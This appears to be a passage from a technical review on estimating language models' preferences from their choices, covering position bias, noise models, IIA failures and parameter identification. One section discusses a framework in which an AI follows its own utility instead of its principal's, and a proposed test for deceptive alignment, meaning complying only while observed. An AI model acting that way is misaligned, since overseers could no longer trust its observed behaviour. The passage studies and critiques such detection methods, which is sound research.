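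The position terms can also change while the shop stays the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview slightly disfavoured the top row, with a coefficient of −0.071, but the official release that replaced it favoured the top row, with a coefficient of 0.586. In the main experiment, the official release's top-row coefficient rose from 0.344 in early August 2025 to 0.659 in late September with the same prompt, while the coefficients for Claude and GPT-4.1 hardly changed. A correction based on an old estimate of b could therefore add bias instead of removing it. This is a reason to collect both orders, or a full shuffle, in every new study.

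Allouah and colleagues also replaced the screenshot with a plain text list of products. Being listed first rather than last still multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by 7.5 for Claude and 2.9 for GPT-4.1, while Gemini favoured the third position. The position effects therefore do not come only from reading images. However, the model had to reply with the product's number in the list as well as its name, so position and label again coincide. Printing shuffled numbers next to the products would separate the two effects.

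## How the assumed form of noise changes the estimated preference

Most of the estimates so far assume one form of noise, an independent error of constant size added to each option's utility. Economists who study human choices have proposed several other forms, and the same answers can imply different preferences under different forms. The form of the noise also determines whether a majority choice reveals a preference, and how adding a third option should change the odds between the other two.

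### Five forms of noise

In the table, d is V(A) − V(B) and Λ(z) is the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The position term is zero and the temperature is 1.

| Form of noise | Probability of A over B | Share of a dominated option | Effect of a larger utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive logit or probit | Λ(κd) or Φ(d/s) | positive, near 50% if the gap is small | errors become rarer |
| Option-specific variances | Φ(d/√(s_A² + s_B²)) | positive, higher for noisy options | errors become rarer if the variances stay fixed |
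| Tremble | 1 − h/2 if d > 0, h/2 if d < 0 | h/2 | none |
| Random preference parameter | share of parameter draws that favour A | zero | none, unless the indifference point moves |
| Error scaled to the menu's range | Λ(k·d/range) | positive | none if the range grows in proportion |

Harless and Camerer (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, model noise as trembles, meaning that choosers have a definite preference in every pair and make mistakes at the same rate in all pairs. Loomes and Sugden (1995), in *Incorporating a Stochastic Element Into Decision Theories*, make the preference random. The chooser draws a new degree of risk aversion for each decision and picks the best option without error. Wilcox (2011), in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, divides the utility gap by the range between the best and worst outcomes in the menu, which he calls contextual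 utility.

The five forms differ most clearly when one option dominates. Suppose someone with constant relative risk aversion r chooses between a certain $51 and a certain $50. The utility of x dollars is x^(1−r)/(1 − r), or log x when r = 1. Neither option is risky, so r should not matter. But an additive logit with κ = 1 gives the $51 a share of 73% at r = 0 and only 50.01% at r = 2, because the utility gap shrinks from 1 to 0.0004 while the error stays the same size. With a tremble of h = 0.1, the share is 95% at both values of r, and with a random r it is 100%. If the error scales with the menu's utility range, the share is Λ(k), because the gap between the only two options is the whole range. This share exceeds 99.9% for k = 10.

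The forms also make different predictions about easy choices. As Helzner describes it, the softmax has one parameter that runs from random choice to perfect maximisation. Unlike a tremble, it therefore cannot represent an agent that gets close calls right but still garbles 5% of its answers when the stakes are large. With a random r, multiplying all payoffs by ten leaves the indifference value of r unchanged, so the predicted share of choices stays the same even though the utility gap grows.

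In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment, all twelve language models gave the dominating portfolio the higher probability on every dominance menu. This score does not measure how much higher the probability was. For example, a portfolio with a 12% return and a standard deviation of 20% dominates one with 8% and 30%. With the estimates for Llama 3.1 8B, the better portfolio has 7.8 more points of utility, but κ is so small that the split is only 58% to 42%. A random preference parameter alone cannot produce that split, because every risk-averse draw ranks the better portfolio first. Token sampling is additive noise by construction, so random preferences can only describe the remaining variation, such as differences in β across wordings.

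Assuming that all options have the same error variance can also distort the estimated utilities. Suppose X has a utility lead of 1 over both Y and Z. The errors of X and Y have a standard deviation of 0.5, and Z's error has a standard deviation of 2, perhaps because its description is vague. X then beats Y in 92% of choices but beats Z in only 69%. An analyst who assumes a standard deviation of 0.5 for all three errors would estimate X's lead over Z at 0.34 and conclude that Z's utility is 0.66 higher than Y's. A direct comparison of Y and Z would reveal the mistake, because each would be chosen half the time. The model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to descriptions of events allows the variances to differ, which requires one more parameter per event.

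### A risky share that falls and then rises

Additive noise causes problems even when neither option dominates. One example is a choice between $50 for sure and a gamble that pays $100 or $10 with equal probability. At r = 0 the gamble has a utility of 55 and the sure sum has 50, so a logit model with κ = 1 gives the gamble a choice share of Λ(5), or 99%. At r = 1 the utilities are 3.45 and 3.91, and the gamble's share is 39%. The table adds two other values of r and two other forms of noise.

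| r | Utility gap, gamble minus sure sum | Additive logit, κ = 1 | Random r | Error scaled to range, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 99% | 64% | 64% |
| 0.5 | −0.98 | 27% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | −0.46 | 39% | 13% | 12% |
| 2 | −0.035 | 49% | 1% | 2% |

In the random-r column, r varies around its stated value with a logistic distribution, so the share of choices that take the gamble is Λ(2.5 · (0.22 − r)), where 0.22 is the value of r at which the chooser is indifferent. Both alternatives to an additive error predict that a more risk-averse chooser takes the gamble less often, but with an additive error the share falls until r reaches about 0.5 and then climbs back towards 50%.

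A language model that takes the gamble in 39% of draws could therefore have r = 1 or r ≈ 0.28 under the additive logit, and no number of further draws from this menu would show which is correct. With the settings in the table, the other two noise forms both give an r of about 0.40.

The additive model also limits how high the estimate of r can go. The lowest share of gamble choices it can predict is 27%, so no value of r would fit a language model that took the gamble in only 10% of draws. Maximum likelihood would return the closest match, r = 0.5, however risk-averse the language model was. Raising κ to 5 lowers the minimum share to about 0.7%, but the minimum still occurs at r = 0.5.

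Apesteguia and Ballester (2018), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, argue that this problem affects the standard use of random-utility models for risk and time preferences. Their 2015 working paper gives a proof for risk. With independent additive errors, the predicted share of the gamble depends only on its utility minus that of the safe option. This gap is negative at some r, because a sufficiently risk-averse chooser prefers the safe option. But as r grows further, the utility of every payoff above one dollar approaches zero, so the gap must rise back toward zero, and the gamble's predicted share rises with it. The result therefore holds for every continuous error distribution and for every pair of gambles that risk aversion can order, provided that neither dominates. It also holds for constant absolute risk aversion, the other standard formula.

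Larger payoffs make the problem worse. If the prompt in the example states the amounts in cents instead of dollars and κ stays at 1, the turning point drops from 0.50 to about 0.34. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the turning point converges to the indifference value, here 0.22, as the payoffs grow. Switching currency units in the prompt could therefore lower the highest r that an analyst can find, even if the chooser stays the same.

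They also measured the effect in data from an experiment in which 253 Danish adults made 7,928 choices between pairs of gambles. The turning points for the 36 pairs in which neither gamble dominated ran from −1.7 to 2.3. The two fitted models both included a tremble but differed in where they placed the remaining noise.

| Group | r, additive logit | r, random preference | r, additive logit with fixed scale | r, random preference with fixed scale |
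|---|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.66 | 0.75 | – | – |
| Most risk-averse half | 1.03 | 1.23 | 0.69 | 1.27 |
| Most risk-averse fifth | 1.47 | 1.87 | 0.71 | 1.92 |

For the whole sample, the 95% interval for the difference is 0.07 to 0.13. In the additive model, the estimated scale rose from 0.275 for all participants to 129 for the most risk-averse fifth, so the model accounted for much of their caution as a lack of noise. When Apesteguia and Ballester held each model's scale at its full-sample value, the additive estimate hardly changed between groups, as the last two columns show.

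Nobody knows the participants' true r, so these data can't establish which estimate is right. But changing the assumed error term can move r by 14% on average and by 28% for the most risk-averse fifth of participants. The columns with a fixed scale matter most for comparing language models, because an analyst who assumed the same κ for all of them would shrink the estimated differences among the most cautious ones.

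The same mechanism applies to time preferences, but its practical effect was negligible. The two forms of noise gave similar yearly discount rates, 27.4% and 26.5%, because the lowest turning point among the Danish questions was a discount rate of 425%. That would change if both payments were further in the future. Moving the earlier payment from one month to five years, while keeping the two-year gap between payments, would lower the turning point to about 24%, which is within the ordinary range.

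One correction that works only for some menus is to replace each gamble's utility with its certainty equivalent, the sure sum that the chooser values equally. In the example, the gamble's certainty equivalent falls from $55 at r = 0 to $43, $32 and $18 at the other three values of r, so its share of choices falls throughout. The method fails when two gambles have the same worst outcome, because both certainty equivalents approach that outcome as r grows.

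Wilcox's scaling by range works when both gambles use the same three outcomes and one is a more spread-out version of the other. Apesteguia and Ballester give a counterexample with more outcomes. The riskier gamble pays 0, 10, 90 or 100 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. The safer one pays 50 with probability 0.9, and 0 or 100 with probability 0.05 each. With k = 10, the riskier gamble's share of choices rises from 28% to 32% as risk aversion increases from r = 0.7 to r = 0.9.

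### Utility that is linear in risk aversion

Buchanan and Foster avoid the problem by requiring systematic utility to be linear in the risk parameter, citing Apesteguia and Ballester's result. Their formula, V = μ − βR, meets this requirement. For the example menu, the safer portfolio's utility minus the riskier one's is −7 + 419β. This difference grows with β, so the safer portfolio's share rises with β too. Apesteguia and Ballester prove the corresponding result for utilities that subtract a multiple of the variance.

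One drawback is that V falls when a return rises past a certain point. V is the average of x − βx² over the possible returns x, and that expression peaks at x = 1/(2β). For Ministral 3 8B, with β = 0.0114, the peak is at a return of 44%. The riskiest portfolios in the experiment have a standard deviation of 55%, so if their returns are normally distributed with a mean of 18%, about a third of those returns would exceed 44%. For Gemma 4 31B, with a β of about 0.004, the peak is above 100% and the problem matters much less.

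The formula also implies that aversion to a gamble of fixed size increases with the starting return, whereas constant relative risk aversion implies that it decreases. The formula uses only a portfolio's mean and standard deviation, so it cannot describe a dislike of rare large losses. Because β is measured per percentage point, an estimate of 0.005 cannot be converted directly into the r that economists report for people.

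Linearity doesn't determine the form of the noise either. A β that varies from draw to draw and an additive logit error predict different responses to doubled stakes, like the two readings of token probabilities discussed earlier. If the errors are symmetric, both predict that a menu splits evenly when the return difference divided by the difference in R equals β. Estimates from menus with a nearly even split should therefore depend less on the assumed noise than estimates from menus with a lopsided split.

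### Majority choices and lopsided errors

That agreement depends on symmetry, and so does the more basic inference that a chooser who usually picks A prefers A. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) makes this argument. Let η be A's error minus B's. The chooser picks A when d + η is positive, and so picks A more than half the time when d plus the median of η is positive. If that median is zero, the option chosen more often has the higher systematic utility. Independent errors from one common distribution guarantee a zero median because their difference is symmetric around zero, but assuming only that the errors average zero does not guarantee it.

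Without an assumption about the form of the noise, a 60% share for A is compatible with any utility difference d. For example, if the noise η equals a with probability 0.6 and −1.5a with probability 0.4, where a > |d|, then the noise averages zero and the model chooses A 60% of the time whether d is positive or negative.

Variation across wordings could easily be lopsided. Suppose that a language model's log-odds gap for A over B is 1 in six of ten equally reasonable wordings and −4 in the other four. The average gap is −1, which favours B, and the departures from it are 2 and −3. At a temperature near zero, the model answers A in six of the ten wordings. At τ = 1, it answers A 73% of the time in those six and 2% of the time in the other four, or 45% overall. The majority choice switches from A to B when the temperature rises, although the token scores stay the same.

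When a model answers a single prompt directly, sampling noise is symmetric, so the option that wins most draws has the higher token score, including any position term. A researcher who can read the scores needs no assumption about noise to tell which option scores higher. To combine wordings, the researcher must still decide whether "the preference" means the average gap between the options or the answer in most wordings, which disagree in the example.

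Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times to resolve the ambiguity in human choices, because people tend to decide faster when the utility gap is larger. A language model that answers with a single token does the same amount of computation for easy and hard choices, so its response time doesn't indicate the size of the gap. The length of written reasoning might be a substitute, but researchers would first have to show that the reasoning gets shorter as the utility gap grows.

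### Adding a dominated option

Additive logit noise also implies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). A language model satisfies IIA trivially within one prompt, because the odds between A and B depend only on their two scores. Once the model has computed scores for A, B and C, discarding answers of C leaves those odds unchanged. Adding C to the prompt can change them, because the model then computes new scores for A and B as well.

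The odds did shift when Buchanan and Foster added a dominated third portfolio, as the first section reported. Their index is 2/(1 + exp(|D|)), where D is the position-corrected change in the log-odds between the original pair. The table gives the shift in log-odds implied by each model's average index, divided by κ to express it in points of annual return.

| Model | Index | Shift in log-odds | Shift in points of return |
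|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.322 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.498 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.503 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.586 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.644 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.763 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.802 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.824 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
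| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 0.2 | 4.1 |

Dividing by κ changes the ranking considerably. Gemma 4 31B has the worst index, but its shift is equivalent to less than two points of return. Llama 3.1 8B has the best index because its κ is small, but the irrelevant portfolio moves its relative valuation by about four points. For the open-weight models, these conversions are lower bounds on the average shift because the index is a curved function of D. For the GPT and Claude models, sampling noise biases these conversions upward, because it makes D differ from zero even when the true odds are stable, and taking the absolute value prevents positive and negative errors from cancelling.

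Buchanan and Foster report that the index and equal treatment of identical portfolios "covary strongly", and they suggest that sensitivity to position also makes the odds fragile. In their published figures, the correlation across the twelve models is only about 0.24, or 0.42 using ranks. Gemma 2 9B treats identical portfolios almost evenly but has one of the lowest IIA scores, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite shows the reverse pattern. A large κ also lowers both scores, which would produce some correlation even without a common cause. Position may still contribute, but these averages are weak evidence that it does.

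The index does not record the direction of the shift, so it does not show what went wrong. If adding the third portfolio shrinks all gaps by the same factor, κ has changed and β is intact, but if choices shift toward safer portfolios, the apparent preference has changed. Regressing the gaps from three-option prompts on return and risk would distinguish the two cases.

### A second utility or a sensitive reader?

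Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, offers another interpretation of IIA failures. In his model, an AI agent chooses on behalf of a human principal. With probability π it follows the principal's utility, and otherwise it follows its own. For an option x in a menu S, this gives

P(x, S) = π · H(x)/ΣH(y) + (1 − π) · M(x)/ΣM(y)

where H and M are positive weights for the principal and the AI, equivalent to exponentials of systematic utility, and the sums run over the menu. Each part is a logit model and satisfies IIA, but their mixture generally does not. Suleymanov proves that, with at least three options in all, the mixture satisfies IIA only if π is 0 or 1 or if the two sets of weights are proportional.

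In one of his examples, the principal weights x, y and z in the ratio 3:2:1, the AI weights them 1:2:3, and π is one half. When all three are available, each is chosen a third of the time, so the odds between x and y are even. Without z, the share of x is the average of 3/5 and 1/3, or 7/15, so the odds favour y. The odds change because half the choices made from the AI's own utility go to z when it is available, which reduces that utility's influence on the odds between x and y.

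If the analyst also observes the principal's choice probabilities Q, an IIA failure reveals π. For the menu S of three options and the pair T = {x, y},

π = [P(x,S)P(y,T) − P(y,S)P(x,T)] / [P(x,S)Q(y,T) − P(y,S)Q(x,T) + Q(x,S)P(y,T) − Q(y,S)P(x,T)]

In the example, the numerator is 1/45 and the denominator is 2/45, so π = 1/2. Subtracting the principal's part from P then gives the AI's own weights. If the AI's choices match the principal's exactly, we cannot tell from the data whether the AI shares the principal's utility or defers to it, which would matter as soon as its deference weakened.

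When there are four or more options, the AI's choices alone are generically enough to identify the two sets of weights, but not to tell which set is the AI's and which is its principal's. In another of Suleymanov's examples, the same choices fit both an AI that follows its principal three quarters of the time and one that does so a quarter of the time.

Buchanan and Foster's results are a reason to doubt that IIA failures indicate a second utility. Their prompts mention no principal, so in Suleymanov's model π should be zero and IIA should hold. Even without a principal, the language model could mix two utilities, for instance those of cautious and bold writers in its training data, but there is a limit to how much a mixture can change the odds between A and B when the added option is dominated. Any utility that values return and dislikes risk gives portfolio C less weight than either A or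 B, so C gets less than a third of the choices under that utility. Adding C therefore multiplies the utility's probabilities for A and B by a common factor between 2/3 and 1. Averaged over the mixture, the probabilities of A and B each shrink by a factor in that range, so the odds between them can change by a factor of at most 1.5, which corresponds to an index of at least 0.8.

Nine of the twelve models score below 0.8, including five open-weight models, whose scores contain no sampling noise. The argument holds for any number of utilities, so adding more writers cannot explain the results either. The scores for A and B must have changed when the prompt got longer, because of the new option, the new wording around it or the longer list.

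Range-scaled error, one of the forms of noise in the table at the start of this section, can produce such a change with a single stable utility. Given the $50 and the gamble from the earlier example, a chooser with r = 1 and k = 10 picks the gamble 12% of the time. Adding a third option worse than both, an even chance of $40 or $1, doubles the range of utilities and halves the log-odds between the original two. The gamble's share of choices between those two then rises to 27%. An analyst who knew only the two-utility explanation could mistake this for a hidden taste for risk.

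Suleymanov's formula can also return a plausible number for an AI that has no second utility. Suppose an AI ranks x, y and z as the principal in the example does, but its log-odds are 1.5 times the principal's in pairs and 0.75 times in menus of three. The formula gives π = 0.97 for x and y, which looks like an AI that almost always defers, but it gives 1.05 for y and z, which is impossible for a probability. Suleymanov's proportionality condition requires π to be the same for every pair and menu, so checking several of them would show that the formula doesn't fit this AI.

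A simpler experiment would list the third option but mark it as sold out. In the two-utility model, an option that the AI cannot choose has no effect on the odds between the others. If the odds shift anyway, the text of the menu is responsible. Suleymanov proposes comparing π in monitored tests and in ordinary use to measure deceptive alignment, meaning that an AI complies only while observed. The sold-out check matters for this comparison because the two settings will usually differ in wording and menu length too, and a language model sensitive to either could appear deceptive without having a second utility.

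## When utility parameters cannot be told apart

An analyst can assume the right form of noise and still fail to recover a preference, because very different parameter values may predict the same choices. This happens when a language model never varies its answers, when two parameters affect choices only through their product, when the task never uses one of the parameters, or when the quantity of interest is a ratio whose denominator is close to zero. Estimation software usually still prints a number for every parameter in these cases.

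### Answers that never vary

In the first section's example, a noise-free model picks the riskier portfolio B when its standard deviation is 20% and the safer portfolio A when B's is 30%, which confines its risk aversion β to between 0.0076 and 0.0167. Suppose that a language model gives these two answers in all of 20 draws per menu. With no position effect and a temperature of 1, the likelihood of the answers is

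L = Λ(κ(7 − 419β))²⁰ · Λ(κ(919β − 7))²⁰

where Λ is the logistic function. For any β between the two bounds, both brackets are positive, so raising the utility scale κ pushes both probabilities towards 1. The table gives the logarithm of the likelihood, which can never exceed zero.

| β | κ = 1 | κ = 5 | κ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0090 | −5.7 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| 0.0105 | −2.8 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.0150 | −8.0 | −0.55 | 0.00 |
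| 0.0200 | −32 | −138 | −552 |

The data rule out the last row but can't rank the first three, and κ has no finite estimate. Statisticians call this complete separation. Helzner notes the same problem for the sensitivity α in a softmax model, where the likelihood keeps rising with α if every observed choice is the best option.

Separation produces a very large estimate of κ, whose size depends on when the software stopped searching. The estimate of β settles near 0.0105, where the two utility gaps are equal, so it reflects the analyst's menus rather than the model's preference. The standard error of β is also arbitrary, since it is 0.0009 with κ held at 1 but 0.03, about three times the estimate, with κ held at 5.

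A model that answers "A" to every prompt, including the mirrored ones, also produces a very large coefficient, but on the position term b. Its answers place no bounds on β. Analysts should therefore check which coefficient is very large before they interpret unanimous answers as a strong preference.

Penalised likelihood gives a finite estimate by subtracting a penalty that grows with the coefficients. With a penalty of κ²/2, the example gives κ ≈ 1.6. Either making the penalty 100 times weaker or collecting 100 times as many draws under the original penalty raises the estimate to 3.1. The estimate keeps growing as draws accumulate, whereas it would converge if the data identified κ.

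A Bayesian prior has a similar effect. When κ is large, the likelihood is almost flat between the two bounds and almost zero outside them, so the posterior distribution of β is roughly the prior cut off at the bounds, and the prior determines where the posterior mean falls between them. A flat prior gives a posterior mean of 0.0122. A prior that declines exponentially from zero with a mean of 0.005, a typical value in Buchanan and Foster's estimates, gives 0.0109.

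A better remedy is to add a menu between the first two. If B's standard deviation is 25%, a model with β = 0.0109 would be indifferent, so the model's choice narrows the interval for β. Repeating this also leads to menus on which the model does not always choose the same option, and its choice shares on those menus help estimate κ.

With an open-weight model, the token scores determine κ and β directly. Suppose the score gap is 9.86 in favour of B on the first menu and 20.14 in favour of A on the second. Adding the two gaps gives 500κβ = 30, so κβ = 0.06. Substituting this into the first gap gives κ = 5 and β = 0.012. Sampled choices from the same model would almost always be unanimous, so they would give only the range.

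### Beliefs multiplied by utilities

Expected utility multiplies the probability of each outcome by its utility, so choices show only the combined effect of the two. In the insurance task from the temperature experiments, a claim has three possible outcomes, in which neither, one or both of two investigators agree that it deserves investigation. Helzner fixes the utility of the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, which leaves one unknown utility. If the choices imply an expected utility of 0.6 for claim X and 0.4 for claim Y, both rows of the table fit those values.

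| Utility of the middle outcome | Probabilities for X (neither, one, both) | Probabilities for Y (neither, one, both) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.36, 0.40, 0.24 | 0.56, 0.40, 0.04 |

The first row describes a chooser who is optimistic about both claims and values partial agreement at the midpoint. The second describes a pessimist who values partial agreement almost as much as full agreement.

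Helzner proves that choices identify α if the expected utilities are known and at least one menu contains options with different expected utilities. The log-odds of choosing one such option over the other is α times the difference in their expected utilities, so dividing by that difference gives α. If the expected utilities are unknown, the choices identify only this product, and recovering α depends on the design and the prior.

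When Helzner simulated choices from 50 sets of known parameters, the 90% interval for α contained the true value in 45 cases. The intervals for beliefs and utilities were wide and narrowed slowly with more data. Errors in the belief and utility estimates were also correlated, as one would expect if a wrong belief can offset a wrong utility.

An analyst can detect this failure by comparing the posterior with the prior. If the two have nearly the same width, the choices have added little information. A strong correlation between the posterior draws for beliefs and utilities is another sign. The usual calibration check, described in the next section, can miss the problem because it examines one parameter at a time.

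Counting parameters can sometimes show in advance that no amount of data will identify them. Helzner's model uses a set of weights to compute beliefs from each option's numerical features. The simulations had 10 free weights and up to 14 independent differences in expected utility between the 15 options. A numerical check at 20 sets of weights found that these differences determined the weights locally. In the experiments with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each option had 32 features, giving 64 free weights for the insurance claims and 96 for the urn bets. With 30 options there are only 29 independent differences, so many sets of weights must fit equally well even with unlimited choices.

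If the prompt states the probabilities and the model uses them, beliefs are no longer an unknown in the product. Suppose the log-odds of choosing the best outcome for sure over the worst for sure are 8. Since their utilities are 1 and 0, α must be 8. If the log-odds of choosing the middle outcome for sure over an even chance of the best or worst are 2, then 8 · (v − 0.5) = 2, so the middle utility v is 0.75. Helzner proves more generally that, with K outcomes, choices among at least K sufficiently different gambles identify α and all the utilities, as long as the menus link the gambles together.

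Helzner compared 50 choices with inferred probabilities against a mixture of 25 such choices and 25 with stated probabilities, in 100 simulated data sets. The mixture narrowed the interval for the utilities by only about 0.8%, left their average error statistically unchanged, and did not detectably improve the estimate of α. Doubling the inferred-probability choices from 25 to 50, by contrast, cut the error in α by 27%.

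The gain is small partly because the simulated choosers were noisy. The prior for α had a median of 1, and at that value a chooser picks even the best outcome over the worst only 73% of the time. Each choice between the middle outcome and the even gamble provides at most α²/4 of information about v. At α = 1, 25 such choices give a standard error of at least 0.4, which is too large to be of much use when v is already known to lie between 0 and 1. At α = 10, the same number of choices could reduce the standard error to about 0.04 if v is close to 0.5.

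GPT-4o's estimated α in the urn task ranged from 52 to 110, so stated probabilities could be far more useful for such a model than the simulations suggest, but only if they are close to its point of indifference. If α is 100 and v is 0.6, the log-odds of choosing the middle outcome over the even gamble are 10. The answers would be unanimous, and the analyst would learn only that v exceeds 0.5. Helzner proposes designing more informative gambles as future work.

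An extension of the GPT-4o insurance experiment in *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* added 300 choices at each of five temperatures, using a pool of 30 gambles with stated probabilities. The estimated sensitivity tended to be lower for stated probabilities than for inferred ones, although at some temperatures the intervals were consistent with equal sensitivities. If the sensitivities differ, forcing them to be equal can bias the estimated utilities. Estimating separate sensitivities avoids this, because the choices with stated probabilities can identify both their own sensitivity, α, and the utilities.

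Patience raises the same difficulty. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a working paper published by the US Federal Reserve, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) asked language models to accept or reject job offers, with a stated chance of dying in each period. Their decisions depend on the weight they place on future income multiplied by the probability of surviving to receive it. If that product is 0.90 and the stated risk is 5%, a model that takes the risk into account has a weight of about 0.95, and a model that ignores it has a weight of 0.90. Raising only the stated risk would help distinguish the two, because the product should fall for the first model and stay the same for the second.

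### Belief weights and decision noise

Noise can also be confused with beliefs. Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, tried to separate them in a classic experiment with two bingo cages that contain different proportions of two kinds of ball. The chooser learns the prior probability that the sample came from cage A, sees six balls and guesses the cage. Under Bayes' rule, the log-odds of A are the sum of two terms. One comes from the prior probability and the other from the sample. Mu and colleagues allow a chooser to weight them incorrectly:

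log [q/(1 − q)] = w₀ + w₁ · sample term + w₂ · prior term

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp((1 − 2q)/σ))

Here q is the chooser's belief in A, and σ is the decision noise when a correct guess has a reward of 1. Correct beliefs have w₀ = 0 and w₁ = w₂ = 1. The chooser neglects the prior if w₁ is larger than w₂, and neglects the sample if w₂ is larger. Like κ and τ, reward and noise affect choices only through their ratio, so a larger σ could also mean that the chooser cares less about being right.

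Without decision noise, choices can't identify the size of the weights. A chooser with w₁ = w₂ = 0.01 has beliefs close to 50% but still picks the same cage as a perfect Bayesian every time. With decision noise, the weights can be identified because the chooser's belief q must stay between 0 and 1. When the prior probability is close to 0 or 1, q approaches the same limit for any positive w₂. The remaining error rate is then 1/(1 + exp(1/σ)), which gives σ. Once σ is known, the weights can be estimated from choices in less extreme cases.

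However, Mu and colleagues also show that this may help little in practice. They compare a chooser with w₁ = w₂ = 0.8 and σ = 0.2 to one whose parameters are all 100 times smaller. The table gives both choosers' beliefs and choices, computed from the two equations.

| Correct probability of A | Belief, first chooser | Belief, second chooser | Picks A, first chooser | Picks A, second chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
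| 60% | 58% | 50.1% | 69.1% | 69.2% |
| 70% | 66% | 50.2% | 83.7% | 84.5% |
| 90% | 85% | 50.4% | 97.2% | 98.8% |
| 99% | 98% | 50.9% | 99.1% | 99.99% |

When the evidence is moderate, q moves away from 50% almost in proportion to the weights, so choices depend mainly on the weights divided by σ. The choosers differ noticeably only when the evidence is extreme. At 99%, the first chooser makes about one mistake in 117 guesses and the second about one in 10,000. Even then, the first chooser has a 5% chance of making 350 guesses without a mistake.

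The version of the experiment that Mu and colleagues gave to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained no such extreme cases. With prior probabilities between 30% and 70% and six balls, the correct probability of A always lies between about 4% and 93%. The fitted beliefs of GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost flat, meaning that they hardly changed with the sample. Yet GPT-4o achieved 97.5% of the best possible success rate, compared with 96.5% for the human participants and 84.9% for GPT-3.5. The flat beliefs therefore probably reflect the trade-off in the table rather than a failure to learn from the balls.

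The ratio of the weights is easier to identify than their size. GPT-4o weighted the prior and the sample almost equally, while GPT-4 put more weight on the prior. For GPT-4o, a likelihood-ratio test did not reject the hypothesis of correct beliefs plus decision noise. The success rates are also easier to identify than the size of the weights, because they depend only on the choice probabilities.

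Even the ratio depends on where the noise enters the formula. For an earlier experiment with 221 students, the model above gave weights of 2.38 on the sample and 1.86 on the prior, which implies that people neglected the prior. A probit model, which adds the noise to the log-odds, gave 1.05 and 0.97, and Mu and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the weights were the correct Bayesian ones. The first model fitted significantly better, mainly because students sometimes erred on easy cases, which the probit model hardly allows.

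A better design would vary the sample and the prior independently and include prior probabilities near 0 and 1. Researchers can also ask for the probability itself and regress the reported log-odds on the two terms, which gives the weights without an estimate of decision noise. Mu and colleagues apply this approach to a second human experiment. But a language model's reported probability may not be the one that guides its choice, so researchers would need to check that the reports predict the guesses.

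### What a dictator game leaves out

A dictator game asks one player to divide a pot of money with another player, who cannot punish a low offer. Cook and colleagues used it to measure language models' aversion to inequality. They assumed the utility function of Fehr and Schmidt, in which players dislike having more than the other player and also dislike having less. Let p be the share offered, γ the aversion to being ahead and ω the aversion to being behind. (The paper calls them α and β.) The utility of an offer is

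v(p) = (1 − p) − γ · max(1 − 2p, 0) − ω · max(2p − 1, 0)

Below an equal split, offering more costs the dictator money but reduces the dictator's advantage, so utility has a slope of 2γ − 1 in the offer. Above an equal split, the slope is −(1 + 2ω), which is negative for all ω ≥ 0. A dictator who chooses without noise therefore offers half if γ is above 0.5 and nothing if γ is below 0.5. ω does not affect the offer, because no such dictator offers more than half.

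An analyst can learn about ω only from occasional offers above half, which the model must treat as errors. Cook and colleagues add a Gumbel error of size λ and allow offers in steps of 10% of the pot. For neighbouring offers around the equal split, this gives

log [P(40%)/P(50%)] = −(2γ − 1) / (10λ)

log [P(60%)/P(50%)] = −(1 + 2ω) / (10λ)

Every further step on the same side changes the log-odds by the same amount. The data therefore determine only two slopes, but the model has three unknowns. For Microsoft's Phi 4, the published estimates are equivalent to the third row of this table, and the other rows predict exactly the same offers.

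| γ, aversion to being ahead | ω, aversion to being behind | λ, size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0 | 0.067 |
| 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 1.48 | 1.82 | 0.31 |
| 3.65 | 6.91 | 1.00 |

When the pot is fixed, the dictator's own payoff and the two inequality terms always change together, so Cook and colleagues' likelihood does not identify the three parameters, however many offers they collect. Varying the size of the pot does not help, because their utility depends only on shares.

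The published bootstrap standard errors for Phi 4 are small, between 0.05 and 0.08 on a logarithmic scale, but this does not show that the data determine the parameters. If the numerical search starts from the same values in every resample, it can stop near the same solution each time, even when many others fit equally well. Restarting the search from widely different values would expose the problem.

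The ambiguity in λ affects two of the paper's conclusions. Cook and colleagues cite the small λ as evidence that Fehr–Schmidt utility fits the models' preferences well, but the table shows that the same offers are compatible with a small or a large λ. At the published values, Phi 4 would make an equal offer only 42% of the time, so noise would considerably affect its choices.

They also conclude that the models, except Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, are more averse to inequality than people are. This holds for aversion to being ahead. If no model enjoys being behind, the published estimates imply a minimum γ for each of the other eight models with estimates, ranging from 0.70 to 1.49. The paper cites human averages of about 0.42 and 0.49 for the two kinds of aversion. The offers alone don't support the comparison for aversion to being behind, since an ω of zero would fit them equally well.

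Google's Gemma 3 had this problem, and it also offered nothing every time, so the software could not produce estimates. Cook and colleagues infer that its aversion to inequality is quite low, but without noise the offers show only that γ is below 0.5, because a dictator with a γ of 0.42, for example, would also keep everything.

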